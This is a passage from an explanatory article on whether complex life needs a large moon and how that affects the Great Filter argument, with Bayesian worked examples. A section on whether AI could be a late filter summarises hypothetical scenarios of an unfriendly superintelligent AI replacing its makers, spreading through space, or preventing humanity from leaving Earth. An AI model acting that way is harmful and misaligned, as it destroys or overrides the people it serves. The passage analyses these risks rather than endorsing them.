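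A planet can also lose its moon, and *Tidal Demise* (2026) considers whether Venus did. A moon of roughly our Moon's mass could have steadied Venus's tilt during its first billion years or so, when the planet may have had surface water. But as the moon spiralled inward and broke apart, it would have released enough energy to threaten that water.

### Tides and tidal pools

The Moon may have mattered for life through its tides as well as its effect on Earth's tilt. Balbus (2014) argued in *Dynamical, biological, and anthropic consequences of equal lunar and solar angular radii* that these tides helped animals move onto land. The Moon and the Sun raise tides of similar strength but slightly different timing, so they alternately reinforce and weaken each other. In his calculation for the Devonian period, when the first four-limbed animals appeared, the daily high tide varies in strength by a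 factor of five.

After an unusually high tide, the sea would have reached less far inland each day and left a chain of pools behind it. The sea refilled the lower pools often, while the highest could dry out over weeks. A stranded fish that could struggle to the next pool was more likely to survive, which would have favoured strong limbs. Balbus added that the shores of a narrowing Devonian seaway would have funnelled and raised the tides, and that the earliest known tracks of four-limbed animals come from a narrow part of that seaway.

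Without the Moon, the tides would be a third as high and much less variable. Balbus calculated this difference but called its effect on evolution "a matter of speculation". Even if he is right about Earth, animals elsewhere might reach land by another route, and complex life can flourish in the sea. His argument also requires a moon whose tides are comparable to the star's, not just a large moon, because most of the variation disappeared when he halved the Moon's apparent width.

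Tides might also have helped life begin. The young Moon was much closer to Earth, and its larger tides could have repeatedly wetted and dried pools where early molecules were forming. *The moon and the origin of life* treats this and several related proposals as speculative, and notes that the seasons could also produce long wet and dry cycles. If the proposal is correct, a moon affects whether microbes arise, the step that Ward and Brownlee thought was fairly easy. Lissauer dismissed the Moon's other roles as "minor things" in his interview with Cooper. His dismissal goes further than the evidence, because his simulations did not include tides, but nobody has shown that any of these roles is essential.

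Ten years after the 2012 result, *Astronomy* still listed the Moon's steadying effect among the conditions for complex life.

### How many planets are at stake

If complex life needs a large moon, only planets with one could support it. An older estimate was that about 1 percent of rocky planets have a large moon. Elser and colleagues examined 64 simulations in which small bodies collided and grew into planets, and looked for impacts that could have produced a lasting moon. They found that 15 of about 180 planets, or 1 in 12, had more than half of Earth's mass and a moon more than half as massive as ours. Allowing for uncertainties in the collisions and in the moons' later orbits, they gave a range from 1 in 45 to 1 in 4.

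Including smaller moons, Elser and colleagues found 88 moon-forming impacts and concluded that nearly half the planets would have a moon able to steady the axis. Their estimate uses a rough test that compares the moon's pull with the star's and ignores each system's particular resonances. If the estimate is even approximately right, moons that steady the tilt are common, although moons as large as Earth's are uncommon.

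The simulations modelled systems like the Solar System, and other kinds of planets may be less likely to have large moons. *Large planets may not form fractionally large moons* (2023) argues that big planets may lack moons that are large in proportion to them. Patel, Quarles and colleagues (2025), in *Tidally Torn*, simulated Earth-like planets in the habitable zones of red dwarfs, the most common stars. Large moons became unstable in well under 100 million years around mid-sized red dwarfs, and most were lost in much less than a billion years even around the largest. Observations cannot yet show how common large moons are. *The JWST Search for Earth-Luna Analogs* (2026) describes a search with the James Webb Space Telescope that could plausibly lead to the first conclusive detection of any moon outside the Solar System.

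Elser and colleagues assumed that planets without large moons would suffer sudden and drastic changes in climate. Jason Barnes guessed that at least 75 percent of rocky planets in habitable zones have tilts steady enough for life. If 1 percent of planets have large moons, replacing the moon requirement with his estimate makes 75 times as many planets suitable. The increase is ninefold if 1 in 12 planets have large moons, as Elser and colleagues estimated, and threefold at their upper estimate of 1 in 4. Barnes said that his figure needed further study. It also leaves out the slow effect of stellar tides and the possibility that animals could adapt to an unsteady tilt.

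## What the result changes in the Great Filter argument

If complex life can manage without a large moon, more planets could have produced a civilisation, yet astronomers still see no sign of one. Hanson (1998) argued in *The Great Filter* that such news is bad for humanity, because the easier it was for life to reach our present stage, "the bleaker our future chances probably are".

### From a silent sky to a filter

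The economist Robin Hanson began with life's tendency to spread. He expected some of humanity's descendants to try to settle other planets, and then other stars, within about a million years, even if most people preferred to stay at home. He also expected them to visibly alter the places they settled. Ten years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in *Where Are They?* (2008) that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so an earlier civilisation would have had plenty of time to spread.

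Yet nearby stars and galaxies show no apparent sign of colonisation. Some critics object that the search for aliens has barely begun. In *The Great Filter*, a review for an International Astronomical Union symposium, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) reply that colonisation on the scale Hanson described would be obvious by now.

The visible universe contains about 10²² stars. If none of them has produced a civilisation that spreads, the chance for any one star can't be much more than 1 in 10²². The obstacles must therefore supply about 22 factors of ten between them:

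E + L ≥ 22

E is the early filter, the obstacles between dead matter and humanity's present stage, and L is the late filter, the obstacles still ahead. Both are measured in factors of ten, so an obstacle that one planet in a hundred gets past counts as two. The lack of any sign of other civilizations is evidence only about the sum, E + L. If one early obstacle turns out to be weak, either the other early obstacles or the late filter must be stronger to keep that sum the same.

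Hanson showed how the 22 factors might arise. He supposed about nine hard steps in biological evolution, such as the origin of life and of sex. He added two more, a suitable planet and star at the start and a civilisation that avoids destroying itself at the end. If these eleven steps each cut the odds a hundredfold on average, they would explain the silence. For a biological step, that means an expected wait of about 30 billion years, roughly a hundred times as long as Hanson thought such steps took on Earth.

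We can't tell from Earth's history which of the biological steps were hardest. Hanson compared them to five locks that a burglar must pick within an hour. The expected times for the locks run from a hundredth of an hour to 100 hours, so the burglar almost always fails. When the burglar does succeed, the 10-hour lock and the 100-hour lock both take about a quarter of an hour on average, because longer delays would have meant failure. Similarly, observers can exist only on planets where every step happened in time.

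The need for a large moon is a different kind of obstacle, because a planet usually gets one early or not at all. Researchers can't learn from fossils how much this need adds to the filter, but they can study it in ways not yet possible for the origin of life: astronomers can estimate how many planets have large moons, and simulations like those of 2012 can test one reason for thinking that life needs them.

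Bostrom applied the argument to Mars and hoped that space probes would find no life there. He reasoned that if life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, it must have started millions of times across the galaxy. The origin of life could then account for few of the 22 factors. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news, because they would rule out more of the early filter.

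### How much a moon requirement supplies

Hanson's and Bostrom's essays both predate the 2012 simulations, so extending their argument to the Moon is an inference. It is a natural one because Wilman and colleagues list the Moon among the Rare Earth conditions that might form an early filter. If 1 percent of planets have a large moon and complex life needs one, the requirement accounts for 2 of the 22 factors of ten. Dropping the requirement is bad news in the same way as finding life on Mars, but much milder.

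Hanson's illustration allows a total of two factors of ten for having the right planet and star. If that obstacle vanished, the other ten steps would have to supply all 22 factors of ten. If they shared the difference equally, the odds of passing each step would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 158. If the final step made up the whole difference, humanity's chance of getting through it would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The lack of any sign of alien civilizations is compatible with either outcome. Choosing between them requires estimating how likely a late filter was in the first place and how large the rest of the early filter could be.

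### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that explaining the silence requires a filter of 22 factors of ten, and that a moon requirement contributes 2. The other early steps contribute between 0 and 30, with every value equally likely. Before looking at the sky, an astronomer assigns a 10 percent chance to a late filter strong enough to explain the silence by itself.

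If that late filter exists, the sky will be silent whatever the early steps are like. If it doesn't, the early steps must supply all 22 factors. With the moon requirement, the other early steps need to supply at least 20, which has a probability of 10/30, or one third. Without it they need at least 22, and the probability falls to 8/30, or about 27 percent. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a late filter once the astronomer has seen the silence:

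P(late filter, given silence) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × p)

where p is the probability that the early steps are enough. The answer is 25 percent with the moon requirement and about 29 percent without it. Seeing the silence therefore adds 15 percentage points to the original 10, and dropping the moon requirement adds about 4 more.

The moon makes a difference only if the other early steps supply between 20 and 22 factors. Below 20, the early filter is too weak even with the moon requirement, and above 22 it is strong enough without it. This band covers just one fifteenth of the assumed range. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

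| Assumption | Late filter, with moon requirement | Late filter, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Other early steps supply 0 to 24 factors | 40.0% | 57.1% |
| Other early steps supply 0 to 100 factors | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| Starting chance of a late filter is 1% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Starting chance of a late filter is 50% | 75.0% | 78.9% |
| One planet in 12 has a large moon | 26.9% | 29.4% |

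The range for the other early steps matters most, because losing the moon's two factors is serious if those steps can barely reach 22 factors but hardly matters if they could supply far more. The starting chance of a late filter strongly affects both percentages but has much less effect on the gap between them.

The example also exaggerates the effect of the 2012 result, because it treats the moon requirement as certain beforehand and refuted afterwards. An astronomer who gave the requirement a 50 percent chance of being real, then lowered that to 20 percent, would raise their estimate of the chance of a late filter only from 27 to 28 percent.

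The example makes two other simplifications that are harder to correct for. It has no weak late filters, although a late filter that supplied only two factors would still leave humanity a 1 in 100 chance. It also treats the moon as independent of the other early obstacles. Wilman and colleagues report the criticism that Rare Earth arguments wrongly assume each condition can vary separately, when, for instance, Earth might not have formed without Jupiter.

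### Whether a late filter would be AI

Bostrom thought a late filter would most likely be a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and almost none survives. Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions are poor candidates because some civilisations would escape them by luck. His list of dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects includes a superintelligent AI with destructive goals. The *Great Filter* entry on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a central topic, also lists surviving the creation of human-level AI as a possible hard step ahead.

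But such an AI would probably be visible. Gregory Lewis (2012), in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, pointed out that an "unfriendly" AI, one whose goals conflict with human welfare, could replace its makers and then spread through space in search of resources. If many civilisations had ended this way, their lasting, expanding AIs should be visible or should already have reached Earth, but astronomers see nothing of the kind. The EA Forum's *Great Filter* entry credits the point to Katja Grace in 2010 and also cites Hanson. In a passage Lewis quotes, Hanson wrote that the disaster can't be an unfriendly AI "because that should be visible".

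Lewis concluded that the more confident we are in a late filter, the less confident we should be that AI is the main danger, and vice versa. If most civilisations fail soon after reaching humanity's stage, something must stop them before they build an AI that expands. Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, also calls the two risks "anti-correlated". If this is right, a rise in the chance of a late filter from 25 to 29 percent is a reason to worry slightly more about other dangers and slightly less about an expanding AI. A reader of Bostrom's list might instead expect the 2012 result to increase concern about AI.

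Others do think AI could be the filter. According to Wilman and colleagues, Garrett argued in 2024 that AI is developing much faster than space travel, so civilisations are likely to build superintelligence before they can live on more than one planet. If AI then destroys them, technological civilisations might last only 100 to 200 years. Putting that lifetime into the Drake equation, with optimistic values for everything else, gives one or two civilisations using radio in the galaxy now.

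Garrett's estimate explains missing radio signals better than missing colonies. To be a filter in Hanson's sense, the AI must also stay at home or destroy itself. Wilman and colleagues call it speculative whether a superintelligence would threaten its own survival, and note that machines are better suited than biological creatures to long journeys between stars.

One of Lewis's readers described an AI that might stay at home because its goals need few resources. For example, it might stimulate pleasure directly in existing beings without trying to create more of them. Such an AI is possible, but nearly every AI would have to be like this to explain the silence. Bostrom made the same point about civilisations that choose not to expand, noting that a single exception could colonise the galaxy.

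In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson raised a further problem for any late filter that works by extinction. Earth should remain habitable for about another 1.5 billion years, which he thought was long enough for another intelligent species to evolve even after a disaster that killed most animals. Such a disaster would delay colonisation without preventing it. An AI that killed its makers and then stopped working might therefore not be a filter, but an AI that survived and prevented anyone from leaving Earth would be one, like the permanent world government that Hanson imagined forbidding colonisation.

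Another reader suggested that AIs do expand, but so fast that nobody sees them coming. A wave of probes crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light years at 99.9 percent of the speed of light would arrive only about 100 years after the light from its departure. A young civilisation would then almost always see an empty sky, because the wave would destroy it soon after becoming visible. A third reader replied that if such waves were common, they would have filled most of the available space long ago, and nearly all civilisations with empty skies would have appeared much earlier than humanity did. The suggestion therefore explains why the sky looks empty but not why Earth was still free for humans to evolve on.

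An early filter would not make AI safe. Lewis gave the example of a universe where a planet has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligent AI. The early filter would completely explain the silence, but humanity would still face a 90 percent chance of disaster. Estimates of AI risk therefore have to come mainly from evidence about AI.

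### How uncertainty weakens the case for a late filter

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the silence is much less surprising than it seems. People usually put a single best guess into each term of the Drake equation, which amounts to treating every guess as certain. A simple example in the paper multiplies nine unknown factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2, to get the chance of a civilisation arising at each star.

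If every factor has its average value of 0.1, each star has a one in a billion chance of hosting a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it is empty is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine factors at random from their ranges, the galaxy was empty 21 percent of the time. The results differ because a few low values among the nine can make the product tiny, and a calculation that uses only the averages leaves out those cases.

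They then did the same with published estimates of the real Drake factors, choosing one at random for each factor and multiplying them. Although most of these estimates are optimistic, this gave a 30 percent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. Their own ranges were wider, especially for the origin of life, which they thought was uncertain by 200 or more factors of ten. In a question-and-answer page on the paper, Sandberg puts the resulting chance of being alone at 53 percent for the galaxy and 30 percent for the visible universe. The average number of civilisations in the galaxy was still 27 million, because a minority of very crowded galaxies raises it.

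Sandberg and colleagues also calculated how much the silence should lower each of these estimates. The most uncertain ones, the chances of life and intelligence arising, fall furthest. The expected lifespan of civilisations falls much less, because its range covers only about seven orders of magnitude. They concluded that the silence gives little reason for pessimism about humanity's survival, though Sandberg added that an early filter doesn't guarantee safety.

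With uncertainties this large, the two factors of ten from requiring a moon make little difference. Some Rare Earth arguments put the number of Earth-like planets per planetary system below 10⁻¹², and Sandberg reports that including such values barely changed the conclusions. Similarly, in the invented example, if the other early steps can contribute anything from 0 to 200 factors of ten, the chance of a late filter given the silence is 11.0 percent with the moon requirement and 11.1 percent without it.

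The conclusion depends on how Sandberg and colleagues represented the future. They let the average lifespan of a civilisation range from 100 years to 10 billion, and the fraction of civilisations that are detectable from 0.01 to 1. Together these ranges cover 10 factors of ten, so the model excludes a late filter of 22 factors of ten. Someone who starts with a serious belief in such a filter, like the astronomer in the example, will find the silence less reassuring. Sandberg also accepts that the result could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than 7 factors of ten. Häggström and Verendel showed that strong correlations between the factors can produce unexpected results, though Sandberg doubts that these correlations overturn the conclusion.

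An older argument gives more weight to a late filter. Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, applied three competing rules for reasoning about one's own place in the universe. Two of them reliably implied that people underestimate the risk of human extinction, and the third did so in some cases. One of the three, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to possible universes with more observers like us, and therefore, as *Annihilating aliens & Rare Earth suggest early filter* notes, to universes where many planets reach humanity's stage. The early filter must then be weak, so a late filter has to explain the silence. In the invented example, this rule makes a late filter almost certain with or without the moon requirement. Grace described all three rules as contentious, and at most one of them can be correct.
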